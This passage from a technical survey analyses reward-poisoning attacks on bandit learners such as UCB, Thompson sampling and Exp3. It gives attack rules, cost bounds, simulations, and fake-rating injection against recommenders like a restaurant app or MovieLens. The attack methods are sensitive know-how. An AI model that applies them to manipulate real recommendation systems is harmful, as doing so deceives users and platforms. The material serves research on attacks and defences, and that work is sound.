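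The bonus grows too slowly to keep up with the attacker's margin. Even without the safety term, UCB can pull a rival arm a second time only when √(log t) exceeds e, which first happens after about 1,600 rounds. By then the attacker has changed just one reward from that arm. If UCB returns, the attacker widens the margin, and a third pull requires √(log t / 2) to exceed e², which does not happen before about round 10⁴⁷.

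Suppose UCB has pulled a rival n times, where n is at least ½·log log t. The proof that UCB will not pull the rival again by round t has three steps.

1. The margin is 3σeⁿ. Since eⁿ is at least √(log t), the margin is at least 3σ√(log t).
2. The rival's bonus in any round up to t is at most 3σ√(log t), because the rival has at least one pull. Its index is therefore no higher than the target's average was at the time of the last attack, minus 2β.
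3. The target's average cannot have fallen by more than 2β since then, provided that all the clean averages stay within their confidence widths. The target's index is its average plus a positive bonus, so it is higher than the rival's.

UCB therefore pulls each rival at most ½·log log t times, rounded up. For a million rounds, that is two pulls.

To bound the cost, Zuo uses the fact that the last margin the attacker needs is at most 3eσ√(log T), one factor of e above the largest possible bonus. The total change to arm i is then at most

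N_i · (Δ_i + 4β(N_i) + 3eσ√(log T)),

with Δ_i counted as zero for arms already worse than the target. Because N_i is of order log log T, the total over all arms is of order Kσ√log T plus the sum of the gaps, up to log log T factors. The bound holds at every horizon simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Zuo regards the log log T factor as the price of not knowing when the run will end. It is a low price, since log log T is about 2.6 for a million rounds and only 5.4 for 10¹⁰⁰ rounds.

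The first version of the attack used powers of 1.1 instead of e. The proof is the same, but the bound on the number of pulls for a million rounds is 14 rather than 2. This difference matters when the gap is large compared with σ, because the attacker has to cancel the whole gap on every pull.

### Thompson sampling

In 2020, Zuo suggested that UCB might be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit because, unlike ε-greedy, it chooses arms without randomness. Zuo's later paper on Thompson sampling, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), shows that randomness alone does not force an attacker to make large total changes to the rewards.

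The learner in that work is the normal version of Thompson sampling with variance 1/N_i. An arm with a very low average can always produce the largest draw, but the tails of the normal distribution are so thin that the chance is negligible once the average is far enough behind. After one pull, an arm's draw has a standard deviation of 1. If its average is 6 below that of a target with many pulls, its chance of drawing a higher value than the target is about one in a billion in a given round, and about one in a thousand at least once in a million rounds.

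When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward until

m_i(t) ≤ m_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)) − 4·exp(N_i(t)) − √(8 log(π²K / 3δ)).

The proof needs one more step than the proof for UCB, because the learner's draws are random as well as the rewards. Let ζ(t) = √(2 log(π²Kt² / 3δ)). The probability that a particular draw in round t is more than ζ(t) from its arm's average is at most 6δ/(π²Kt²). These probabilities sum to at most δ over all arms and rounds, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every draw is within ζ(t) of its arm's average. When this holds, the rival can win round t only if its average is at most 2ζ(t) below the target's.

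2ζ(t) is at most 4√(log t) + √(8 log(π²K / 3δ)). The second term is constant, and the attacker's rule includes it from the start. The first term grows with t, but 4·exp(N_i) is at least as large once N_i reaches ½·log log t. The learner therefore pulls each rival no more often than UCB does, up to rounding, and the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The cost is of order K√log T plus the sum of the gaps and a constant that depends on σ, K and δ, again ignoring log log T factors. The √log T term lacks the factor of σ it has against UCB, because the spread of this Thompson sampler's draws depends only on the number of pulls. With precise rewards, say σ = 0.1, the learner still explores as though σ were 1, so the attacker has to push the rival down much further than with UCB.

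The proof would work in the same way against Liu and Shroff's version, which uses variance σ²/N_i, if the attacker multiplied the last two terms of the rule by σ.

### Simulated costs

Zuo compared the attacks on a two-armed bandit with normally distributed rewards. The target arm had mean 0, the other arm had mean 0.1, 1 or 2, and σ was 0.1, 1 or 2. Each run lasted a million rounds. The table gives the average attack cost for the 2018 attack on UCB and for Zuo's attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling.

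| σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues, UCB | Zuo, UCB | Zuo, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the 2018 attack changes UCB's rewards by 129.4 in total, while Zuo's attack changes them by 2.4. Under Zuo's attack, neither UCB nor Thompson sampling pulled the better arm more than twice in any trial, so the learner lost about a million points of true reward.

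The attack rule accounts for almost all of the 2.4. The attacker lowers one reward by 1 for the gap, about 0.62 for the safety term and 0.82 for the exponential margin. Because the attacker has to cancel the gap only once, each extra unit of gap adds about one unit to the total change in rewards. Under the 2018 attack, an extra unit of gap adds about 118 when σ = 0.1, which means UCB was pulling the better arm about 118 times.

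That count is for a margin Δ₀ equal to σ, so the comparison overstates how much of the improvement requires the exponential margin. If the attacker knew the run would last a million rounds, it could set Δ₀ to 0.8 in the 2018 attack. By the formulas above, UCB would then pull the better arm twice, and the attack cost would be about 5 instead of 129.4. The cost of Zuo's attack is still about half that, mainly because it starts with the first pull, and it doesn't require knowing the horizon.

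At σ = 2 and a gap of 1, the attack cost is 25.0 for Thompson sampling and 30.7 for UCB. UCB's bonus is proportional to σ, so the margin the attacker needs to outweigh it is too, whereas the margin against Thompson sampling doesn't depend on σ. The safety term grows with σ in both cases. Based on the attack rules, the two costs should be equal at σ of about 1.5, with UCB's lower below that point.

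The Thompson sampling figures match a margin of 2.9·exp(N_i) + 2√(log(π²K / 3δ)), which uses the constants in Zuo's proof of the cost bound rather than the larger ones in the algorithm. With the larger constants, the attack cost at σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1 would be nearly 19 instead of 13.9. Even the smaller constants put the rival's average nearly 13 below the target's, though 6 would usually be enough for a run of a million rounds.

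### Lower bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling

Jun and colleagues also left open how small the cost of a successful attack could be. Zuo answers this for two arms with Gaussian rewards and a gap of Δ, when the target is the worse arm and T is large enough.

- **UCB.** If the attack cost is below Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, the learner pulls the better arm more than T/26 times with probability 0.9.
- **Thompson sampling.** If the attack cost is at most Δ + 0.1√(log T), the learner pulls the better arm more than T/10 times with probability about 0.8.

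In both cases, the better arm keeps a fixed share of the rounds, so the attack fails. The bounds hold even if the attacker knows T, and they match the costs of Zuo's attacks up to constants and log log T factors. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026) still cites those attacks as near-optimal.

To prove the UCB bound, Zuo assumes that the learner pulled the better arm no more than T/26 times and looks at the last round in which it pulled the target. This round must come after T/2. By then, the target has at least 25 times as many pulls as the better arm, so its bonus is at most a fifth as large. The target still has the higher index, so the attacker must have closed the gap and also made up for the difference in bonuses. Each reward from the better arm must have changed by an average of at least

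Δ + 0.22σ√(log t / N_1),

where N_1 is the number of times the learner has pulled the better arm. Multiplying by N_1 gives N_1·Δ + 0.22σ√(N_1 log t), which is smallest when N_1 = 1. This is the same calculation that showed why an attacker prefers few pulls.

The bound is weak at practical horizons. For σ = 0.1, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, it is about 0.08, while Zuo's attack has a cost of 2.4. For a gap of 0.1, the bound is negative and therefore vacuous. With σ = 0.1, the term 0.22σ√(log T) exceeds the subtracted 1 only when T is above about 10⁸⁹⁷. The 2020 version gives a bound of Δ + 0.5σ√(log 0.99T), with nothing subtracted, but with an unspecified constant in place of 26. In the first example, that bound is about 1.2.

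The constant 0.22 is small because the proof subtracts a large allowance for noise. UCB's bonus has a factor of 3, of which about 2.8 remains after subtracting the target's own bonus. The proof then subtracts up to about 2.58 for errors in the clean averages. That much is needed only when the learner has pulled the better arm many times, by which point the attacker has already had to cancel the gap on all those pulls. With one or two pulls, the true attack cost is closer to 3σ√(log T). The bound therefore shows how the cost grows with T but is a poor estimate of its size.

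For Thompson sampling, the proof considers an attacker who changes the rewards too little. Between rounds T/5 and T/2, the better arm's average may be below the target's, but the gap is so small that the learner still pulls the better arm with probability greater than T^(−0.1) in each round. The better arm therefore gets at least T^0.8 pulls in that period, or about 63,000 if T is a million. The attacker's total change, spread over so many rewards, now has almost no effect on the average. The attacker therefore loses control in the second half of the run, when the learner pulls the better arm with probability above 0.4 in every round.

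### Efficient exploration and the cost of an attack

Against ε-greedy, the total change to the rewards has to grow as log T, by the lower bound in the previous section. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, a total that grows as √log T is enough. On the news site, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 visitors, Zuo's attack on UCB would typically change one score for article 1 by about 1.8 points and one for article 2 by about 1.7, for a total of 3.4 when added before rounding. Against an ε-greedy learner with c = 100, the total was about 340. The site loses nearly 30,000 points of reading score under either attack.

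Attacking UCB and Thompson sampling takes less reward corruption because they explore more efficiently. They rarely show articles that look bad, so they collect few of the clean rewards that could correct a wrong early estimate.

An ε-greedy learner that explores very little, like the one with c = 0.5 in the simulations by Jun and colleagues, has about the same attack cost as UCB. The order of the costs applies to long runs with a fixed exploration constant, and a learner's exploration settings can matter more at any particular horizon.

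The attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling also require that the attacker can report extreme rewards. In the two-arm example with means 1 and 0, the attacker reports a first reward of about −1.4 for the better arm. Rangi and colleagues prove that if all reported rewards must lie between 0 and 1, UCB pulls every arm at least log(T/2) times in a long enough run, whatever rewards it receives. With this limit, an attacker whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than log T cannot make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T.

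## Attacks that work against any low-regret learner

The attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling use margins derived from those learners' own rules, so the attacker has to know which rule the news site runs. Liu and Shroff's adaptive attack by constant estimation (ACE) needs only the arms pulled and the clean rewards.

### Estimating each gap

ACE builds on the constant attack, in which the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from every reward of a rival arm and succeeds if that amount exceeds the arm's gap. The attacker doesn't know the gap, but it sees the rewards before changing them and can estimate it. Let m_i⁰(t) be the clean average of arm i after round t. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

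α_t = max{ 0, m_i⁰(t) − m_K⁰(t) + β(N_i(t)) + β(N_K(t)) }

and it never changes the target's rewards. The first two averages estimate the gap Δ_i. The widths β, the same as in the attack on ε-greedy, allow for errors in the two averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker always subtracts more than the gap, by at most 2β(N_i) + 2β(N_K).

On the news site, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, suppose articles 1 and 3 have one pull each and scored exactly their means. The attacker subtracts 0.3 for the gap between their means and 0.325 for each confidence width, or 0.95 in total. Once article 1 has 100 pulls and article 3 has 10,000, the widths are 0.054 and 0.007, and the attacker subtracts about 0.36 per pull.

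Liu and Shroff's theorem assumes a learner whose regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ. It states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner pulls the target in T − o(T) rounds and the attack cost is at most of order

(Δ_1 + … + Δ_{K−1} + 4(K−1)β(1)) · log T,

with Δ_i counted as zero for arms already worse than the target. The β(1) term is the price of estimating the gaps. In the example, 4β(1) is about 1.3 per arm, which is more than the gaps themselves. Liu and Shroff conclude that no stochastic bandit algorithm can have low regret and also withstand an online attack.

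### The weak step in the proof

The proof shows that the attacker always subtracts more than the gap, then reuses the argument for the constant attack. That argument relies on subtracting the same amount every time, which leaves an ordinary stochastic bandit with new means, so the learner's regret guarantee applies. Under ACE, the amount changes from pull to pull. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* that the means of the learner's rewards then drift, and that a guarantee for fixed means may not hold.

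The objection is reasonable for a learner that checks for drift. Such a learner could run UCB until some arm's recent rewards differ clearly from its earlier ones, then pull all arms equally often. If false alarms are rare enough, its regret without an attacker is still logarithmic. Once ACE's drifting rewards trigger the switch, the regret guarantee does not constrain what the learner does.

Plain UCB also causes trouble, because ACE's margin over the gap shrinks as the learner pulls the arm. Rewards without any noise are the easiest test, and they satisfy the sub-Gaussian assumption for every σ. The n-th poisoned reward of a rival arm is then β(n) below the target's mean, plus a smaller amount for the target's own width. The average of β(1), …, β(N) is about 2β(N), so after N pulls the rival's poisoned average is behind by roughly

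2β(N) = σ√( 8 log(π²KN²/3δ) / N ).

UCB's bonus for the rival is σ√(9 log t / N), and the attack's margin is σ√(8 log(π²KN²/3δ) / N). Both have the same 1/√N factor, so extra pulls affect which is larger only through the logarithm in the margin. UCB keeps returning to the rival as long as 9 log t exceeds 8 log(π²KN²/3δ), so N² has to grow like t^(9/8). UCB therefore pulls the rival on the order of T^(9/16) times, slightly more than √T, rather than log T times.

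The table shows this calculation round by round for two arms with δ = 0.05, including the smaller terms. It also shows the limit on pulls for the 2018 attack on UCB with the fixed margin Δ₀ = σ.

| Rounds | Pulls of the better arm under ACE, no noise | Limit under the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 | 85 |
| 100,000 | about 130 | 106 |
| 1,000,000 | about 580 | 126 |

ACE still succeeds against UCB, since T^(9/16) grows more slowly than T, but the theorem's logarithmic attack cost does not hold. Against ε-greedy the attack cost is logarithmic, because the exploration schedule fixes how often the learner tries an arm that looks bad. Against a Thompson sampler with variance σ²/N_i, an arm's first poisoned reward is about six standard deviations below the target arm's, so the sampler seldom pulls that arm again.

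One way to repair the attack is to subtract an additional fixed margin ξ, which brings UCB's pulls back to order log T by the same reasoning as for the 2018 attack. Rangi and colleagues prove that subtracting an estimate of twice the gap also works, since the margin is then as large as the gap. The number of changed rewards grows quickly as the smallest gap shrinks.

Neither repair stops the drift, but Garcelon and colleagues remove it by discarding the real reward. They assume that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker reports fresh random noise centred on 0. The learner then faces a true stochastic bandit in which the target is best, so any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T must choose the target in nearly all rounds. Rangi and colleagues achieve the same effect by replacing each non-target reward with exactly 0. Both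 attacks require a known lower bound on the rewards and a target whose mean is above it.

### Simulations and stored batches

Liu and Shroff tested ACE on two arms with means Δ and 0, normally distributed noise with σ = 0.1, and δ = 0.05. They ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds for several values of Δ, with the worse arm as the target. Under ACE, all three learners pulled the target a number of times proportional to T. The total size of the changes ACE made to the rewards grew with Δ and was largest for UCB.

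On ε-greedy, ACE changed the rewards by only slightly more in total than the tailored attack by Jun and colleagues, although it ignores its earlier changes and subtracts the estimated gap plus both confidence widths each time it alters a reward.

On UCB, ACE had a far higher attack cost than the tailored 2018 attack with Δ₀ = σ. The shrinking margin explains only part of the difference, because the noise-free pull counts at 100,000 rounds are fairly close. The margin matters more in longer runs, where UCB's pulls of the better arm more than quadruple each time T grows tenfold.

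In Liu and Shroff's offline version, the attacker edits a stored batch of rewards to make the learner pull the target in the next round, while minimizing the sum of squared changes. For all three learners, this problem is convex and has a solution. In 1,000 trials with five arms and batches of 1,000 rounds, every attack worked. The root of the sum of squared changes was below 10% of the same measure for the original rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling. Unlike the online attacker, the offline one can raise the target's rewards with small changes overall, because a poor arm has few entries in the batch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* studies offline attacks with bounded rewards on learners that start from a stored log.

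### Clean regret and the budget that overturns it

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends an argument by Bogunovic and colleagues to show that every low-regret learner is vulnerable. The argument doesn't require estimating any gap. If a learner's regret without an attacker is at most R(T) in every environment, then an attacker with a budget of order R(T) can force regret proportional to T in some environment.

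The proof compares two worlds with two arms each and the same noise. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 in both worlds, while arm 2 has a mean of 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The learner's clean regret is at most 100 over T = 100,000 rounds.

In the first world there is no attacker. Each pull of arm 2 loses 0.1, so the learner pulls arm 2 at most 1,000 times on average. In the second world arm 2 is the better arm, and the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each of its rewards. Everything the learner observes now has the same distribution as in the first world, so it chooses arms in the same way. It pulls arm 2 about 1,000 times and arm 1 about 99,000 times. The attacker has changed the rewards by about 200 in total, and the learner has lost 0.1 in each of 99,000 rounds, for a regret of about 9,900. (The arm that the attacker promotes here is arm 1.)

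The attacker subtracts at most 2R(T) in total, whatever the size of the gap. If the gap is g in each world, the learner pulls arm 2 at most R(T)/g times in the first world, and the attacker subtracts 2g each time the learner pulls it in the second.

This proof avoids the weak step in the ACE argument because the poisoned rewards have a fixed mean, so the learner's guarantee applies to them directly. The attacker must know to subtract 0.2, but the result limits what a learner can guarantee, so it only requires that such an attacker could exist. Even a learner that suspects an attack cannot distinguish the two worlds, because they produce the same data. It could only protect itself by pulling arm 2 more often in both worlds, which would raise its regret when there is no attacker.

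The budget of 200 is an average. He and colleagues turn it into a strict limit using the fact that a count with an average of 1,000 is at most 2,000 with probability at least one half. An attacker with a budget of 400 can change 2,000 rewards, which is enough to cover every pull of arm 2 with probability at least one half. When the budget covers every pull, the learner's regret is at least 9,800.

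For linear bandits with d features, the theorem needs a budget of only R(T)/d. The proof uses an environment with d unrelated arms, which is an ordinary bandit with K = d. The learner's regret bound limits its total pulls of the inferior arms, so at least one of them gets only a small share. If 1,000 pulls were spread over ten inferior arms, the least-pulled one would get at most 100. In the second world that arm is the best one, and hiding this takes a total change to the rewards of about 20.

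The result applies to strong attackers. A weak attacker must choose its changes before the learner pulls an arm, so it would have to lower arm 2's reward in all 100,000 rounds, for a total change of 20,000.

A budget of order R(T) is enough to attack any low-regret learner, but some can be attacked with less. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the first section's bound on UCB's pulls gives a regret of about 42 over 100,000 rounds, and so a budget of about 83. Zuo's attack on UCB needs less in long runs, because its budget grows only as √(log T), while UCB's regret grows as log T.

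The argument does not apply to learners that have higher regret even without an attack. He et al. note that a learner whose regret is of order T^0.75 without an attack can keep its regret sublinear under larger attack budgets.

### Exp3 and rewards chosen by an adversary

A natural defense is to use a learner that makes no assumption about how rewards arise, and the obvious candidate is Exp3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. The usual description of Exp3 uses losses between 0 and 1, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. The learner keeps a weight for each arm, starting at 1, and each round runs as follows.

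1. It pulls arm a with probability π_t(a), the arm's weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
2. It observes the loss ℓ_t of the pulled arm only.
3. It multiplies that arm's weight by exp(−η·ℓ_t/π_t(a)), where η is a small learning rate, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

The learner divides each observed loss by the probability of choosing that arm, which makes up for how rarely it sees some arms. If an arm with probability 0.5 returns a loss of 0.8, the learner counts it as 1.6. At a probability of 0.1, it counts the same loss as 8. On average over the random choice of arm, each arm's counted loss equals its real one. The regret over T rounds is at most (ln K)/η + ηTK/2. The best choice of η reduces this bound to the √(2TK ln K) given earlier.

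This guarantee also covers stochastic bandits, so the two-worlds argument applies to Exp3. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 527. Exp3 therefore pulls arm 2 at most about 5,270 times in the first world, and the attacker in the second world needs to change rewards by a total of about 1,050. This is more than the attacker needs against the learner in the example, but still only about 1% of T.

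### An attack on any adversarial bandit learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, by Ma and Zhou, gives an attack that works against any learner whose regret over T rounds is at most M·T^p, for some constant M and some exponent p between 1/2 and 1. For Exp3, p is 1/2. The attacker does not know the algorithm or the losses in advance and needs only p.

The attacker first chooses a rule that assigns every arm a false loss in every round. When the learner pulls an arm, the attacker reports that arm's false loss. Because the learner sees only the loss of the arm it pulled, its observations are the same as they would be if the false losses were real. An adversarial learner's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, so it also holds for the false ones, an inference that fails for ACE.

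If the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum of 1, the attacker leaves the target's loss unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each non-target pull then adds at least ρ to the learner's regret on the false losses. Since that regret is at most M·T^p, the learner makes at most M·T^p/ρ non-target pulls. The attacker changes the loss by at most 1 on each of these pulls, so the same number bounds the attack cost, and a learner with lower regret is easier to take over. For Exp3 with three arms, 100,000 rounds and ρ = 0.2, the bound is about 4,060.

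This breaks down if the target sometimes has the maximum loss, since it has no lead over the other arms in those rounds. The attacker fixes this by capping the target's reported loss in round t at 1 − t^(−s), where s is a number the attacker chooses between 0 and 1 − p, and reporting 1 for the other arms as before. The target then leads by at least t^(−s) in every round.

A larger s reduces the cost of lowering the target's loss but allows more non-target pulls. The lead is never smaller than T^(−s), so the learner makes at most M·T^(p+s) non-target pulls. Lowering the target's loss costs at most t^(−s) per round, which adds up to about T^(1−s)/(1−s). The two exponents are equal at s = (1−p)/2, which gives a total cost of order T^((1+p)/2). Against Exp3 that is T^0.75, compared with √T when the target always has a lead. The higher rate applies only when the target's loss is often close to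 the maximum. If this happens in only a few rounds, the capped attack costs about as much as the simpler one, plus roughly 1 for each such round.

Ma and Zhou also prove that an attacker who doesn't know the learner cannot do better than order T^p in general. They take two arms, a better one with loss 0 and a target with loss 0.5, and an Exp3 learner with η proportional to T^(−p). An arm's probability in Exp3 falls only when the learner receives a loss from it. They show that the better arm gets at least

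T/2 − ηT · (expected total loss reported for that arm)

pulls on average. The arm's real loss is 0, so the reported total is entirely the attacker's doing and is part of the attack cost. For the better arm to lose nearly all its pulls, this total has to be about 1/(2η), which is of order T^p. With 100,000 rounds and Exp3's usual learning rate, it is about 190. The lower bound matches the attack when the target always has a lead. Whether T^((1+p)/2) is necessary when it does not is an open question.

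In an adversarial bandit, a learner can have low regret on the true losses and still always choose the arm an attacker wants, such as a product that a seller is promoting. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 1 − 1/√T and the other always has a loss of 1. A learner that pulls only the second arm has regret √T over T rounds, which is within Exp3's normal range. In a stochastic bandit with a fixed gap, by contrast, making the learner choose an inferior arm in nearly all rounds causes regret proportional to T.

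### Experiments on Exp3 and a hardened version

Ma and Zhou tested their attack on Exp3 and on ExpRb, a version that Yang and colleagues designed in 2020 to tolerate corrupted rewards. ExpRb takes an assumed budget Φ as a setting, and its regret bound grows in proportion to Φ. They used two problems, each with two arms. The target arm's loss in every round was 0.5 in the easier problem and 1 in the harder one, and the other arm's loss was always 0. The table shows the results after a million rounds, averaged over 10 trials, with s = 0.25 in the harder problem.

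| Learner | Target pulls, easier problem | Attack cost | Target pulls, harder problem | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = T^0.5 (1,000) | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = T^0.7 (about 15,800) | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = T^0.9 (about 251,000) | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Without an attacker, Exp3 pulled the target in 1.5% of rounds in the easier problem and 0.8% in the harder one. With the attack, the target's share of pulls in the easier problem rose from 81.5% after 1,000 rounds to 96.3% after 100,000, while the attack cost rose about fourfold for each tenfold increase in T. In the harder problem, lowering s to 0.1 raised the target's share after a million rounds from 92.4% to 98.1%, but also raised the attack cost.

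Attacking Exp3 takes much more reward corruption than attacking UCB, because Exp3 keeps returning to arms that look bad and the attacker has to change the reward every time. When all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attack on UCB by Rangi and colleagues needs total corruption of order log T, while an attack on Exp3 that isn't tailored to it needs order √T or more.

ExpRb's guarantee covers only attacks that change rewards by at most Φ in total, and the attack exceeded that in every row of the table, so the results do not contradict the guarantee. Ma and Zhou's attacker has no fixed limit and changes rewards as much as the learner's choices require, so a defender has no safe value of Φ to choose. Raising Φ does weaken the attack. With Φ = T^0.9, the attacker changed rewards by more than half a point per round in the harder problem, and the learner pulled the target arm in only half of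 the rounds, so the attack failed. At that setting, however, ExpRb's regret bound, which is of order KΦ log T, is larger than T unless its constant is very small, and any learner meets a bound larger than T.

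## Attackers with limited means: fake data, bounded ratings and detection

The attacks so far assume an attacker who can change any genuine reward, by any amount, in any round, after seeing which arm the learner pulled. Zeng and colleagues object that few attackers have the access to a system's internal data that Jun and colleagues had in mind. An outsider to a restaurant app, for example, cannot keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can register fake accounts and post invented ratings. These ratings have to fit the app's scale and cannot arrive in every round. However, a fake account can rate any restaurant, whichever one the app recommended, which the earlier model does not allow for.

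An attacker who lacks any one of these powers can still succeed under some conditions. Limiting the size of rewards most increases the amount of manipulation an attack needs.

### Invented records instead of edited rewards

In the fake-data model of Zeng and colleagues, genuine rewards reach the learner unchanged, but the attacker can add fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward. The learner treats a fake record like a real one, updating the arm's average and adding one to both the arm's pull count and the round counter. Zeng and colleagues measure the attack's cost by both the number of fake records and the total distance between the fake rewards and the true means of their arms. An attack succeeds under the same conditions as before, except that both costs must grow more slowly than T and only genuine pulls of the target arm count.

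Suppose a rival arm has 20 pulls and an average reward of 0.6, and the attacker wants to lower the average to 0.1. The 20 rewards add up to 12. Adding one fake record makes 21 rewards, which must add up to 2.1, so the fake reward has to be −9.9. An attacker who could edit genuine rewards could do it by subtracting 10 from one of them. As long as rewards can take any value, an attacker who can only add fake records is hardly worse off than one who can edit genuine ones.

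How low the average must go depends on how long the learner should stay away. Against UCB, the threshold is

ℓ = m_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ₀,

where m_K is the target's average, β is the confidence width from the attack on ε-greedy, and δ₀ is a positive number the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues prove that if rival i's average is at or below ℓ, UCB does not pull it again before round exp(N_i·δ₀²), with probability at least 1 − δ. Until that round, log t is at most N_i·δ₀², so the rival's bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i), is at most 3σδ₀. The rival's index is therefore no higher than m_K − 2β(N_K). The target's average stays above that level, for the same reason as in the attack on ε-greedy, and the target's own bonus lifts its index further.

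The round at which UCB returns to an arm grows exponentially with the arm's pull count, so a short wait before injecting keeps UCB away for much longer. With δ₀ = 0.5, UCB avoids an arm with 20 pulls until round 148, one with 40 pulls until about round 22,000, and one with 60 pulls until about round 3.3 million. If the attacker waits until the rival arm has log T/δ₀² pulls, which is 56 for a million rounds, one injection keeps UCB away from it for the rest of the run.

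A variant of the attack works against Thompson sampling. In a simulation with ten arms, whose true means ranged from 0.9 down to 0.45 for the target, one fake record for each of the other nine arms made the learner choose the target in 99.99% of a million rounds.

### Ratings on a bounded scale

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker in the example cannot report −9.9. The most damaging record it can add is a 0, and it needs 100 of them, since 12/120 = 0.1. In general the attacker needs

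n = N_i · (m_i − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

fake records, where m_i is the rival's average and r_min is the lowest valid reward. The number grows without limit as the threshold approaches the bottom of the scale. If the threshold lies below the bottom, no number of fake records is enough.

In the bounded version of the attack, the attacker waits until the rival has log T/δ₀² pulls, then adds all n fake records at once. Zeng and colleagues show that, for a fixed δ₀, the numbers of fake records and non-target pulls are both on the order of log T. On the news site, with σ = 0.1, δ₀ = 0.4 and 100,000 visitors, an attacker who knew that article 3 had a mean of 0.2 would use a threshold of 0.08. After 72 views of each rival, the attacker would add 378 fake zeros for article 1 and 288 for article 2. By comparison, Zuo's attack, which has no limit on rewards, changes two scores by 3.4 points in total.

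The theorem assumes that the lowest valid reward is at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀ below the target's mean. Ratings of 0 or 1 cannot satisfy this, since 3β(1) alone is 5.4 with σ = 1/2, ten arms and δ = 0.05. Zeng and colleagues point out that in practice the lowest reward only has to lie below the threshold at the moment of the injection. This weaker condition is still hard to meet. For a target with a mean of 0.6 and δ₀ = 0.2, the threshold rises above 0 only after the target has about 410 pulls, and a learner is unlikely to pull a poor arm that often.

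The approach also works against any learner that rarely pulls an arm once its average has fallen behind, including ε-greedy. The attacker must then add enough fake data in advance to offset those later pulls. The ε-greedy learner with c = 100 makes about 680 of them for each article over 100,000 rounds. Keeping the averages at 0.2 for the whole run takes about 1,020 fake zeros for article 1 and about 680 for article 2, before any allowance for noise.

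Rangi and colleagues proved that UCB keeps pulling every arm when rewards are bounded, which also limits an attacker that can edit genuine rewards. UCB pulls the best arm at least log(T/2) times in T rounds. If the attacker's total change grows more slowly than log T, its effect on that arm's average therefore shrinks to zero, and the arm regains its lead. With K arms, the minimum number of pulls is guaranteed once T/(log T)² reaches 36K², which takes about 36,000 rounds for three arms.

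### Batches with waiting times

A site may also limit how many ratings it accepts for an item at one time. In the periodic version of the fake-data attack, the attacker can add at most f records for an arm and must then wait before adding more. Until the last batch arrives, the rival arm's average is still above ℓ, so UCB might pull that arm again and collect genuine rewards that undo the earlier batches.

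Zeng and colleagues set the waiting time to prevent this. After c batches, the rival has N_i + fc records and a lower average, m′. UCB stays away from it as long as

3σ√(log t / (N_i + fc)) ≤ m_K − 2β(N_K) − m′.

Solving for t gives the round by which the next batch has to arrive. The attacker adds the same number of records as before, so the logarithmic bounds still hold. If the run ends before the last batch, the attacker adds fewer records.

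The inequality has a solution only if the first batch brings the rival's average below m_K − 2β(N_K). In the worked example, ten fake zeros lower the average from 0.6 to 0.4. If the target's average minus its safety allowance is 0.34, that batch is too small and the learner may keep pulling the rival.

Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, which they reduced to 0 or 1. They sampled ten films, gave each a reward of 1 with probability equal to its average rating, and made the least popular film the target. The learner was UCB with σ = 0.5, and the attacker used δ₀ = 0.2 and batches of ten. After a million rounds, the target had received 99.68% of pulls under both versions. The wait before the first injection accounts for almost all the other pulls, since the nine other films were pulled 346 times each, or 3,114 times in total.

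When the attacker added the same records at random times, the target's share was 0.02%. A few records can outweigh 346 genuine ratings, but by the middle of an undisturbed run the learner has hundreds of thousands of genuine ratings for the best film, and the same records hardly move that film's average.

The results also suggest that the fake rewards in this experiment were well below 0. Adding ten zeros to 346 ratings that average 0.8 lowers the average only to 0.78, yet UCB never returned to a film after its first batch of ten. The paper gives the top of the reward range as 1 but not the bottom. The experiment therefore supports the attack for bounded rewards in general, but is weak evidence that it would work on a system that accepts only 0 or 1.

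### Fake records before the learner starts

*Beyond Reward Suppression* considers an attacker whose fake rewards must stay within the valid scale. The attacker can add records only to the log from which the learner starts, and the attack is measured by the number of fake records. All rewards after launch are genuine.

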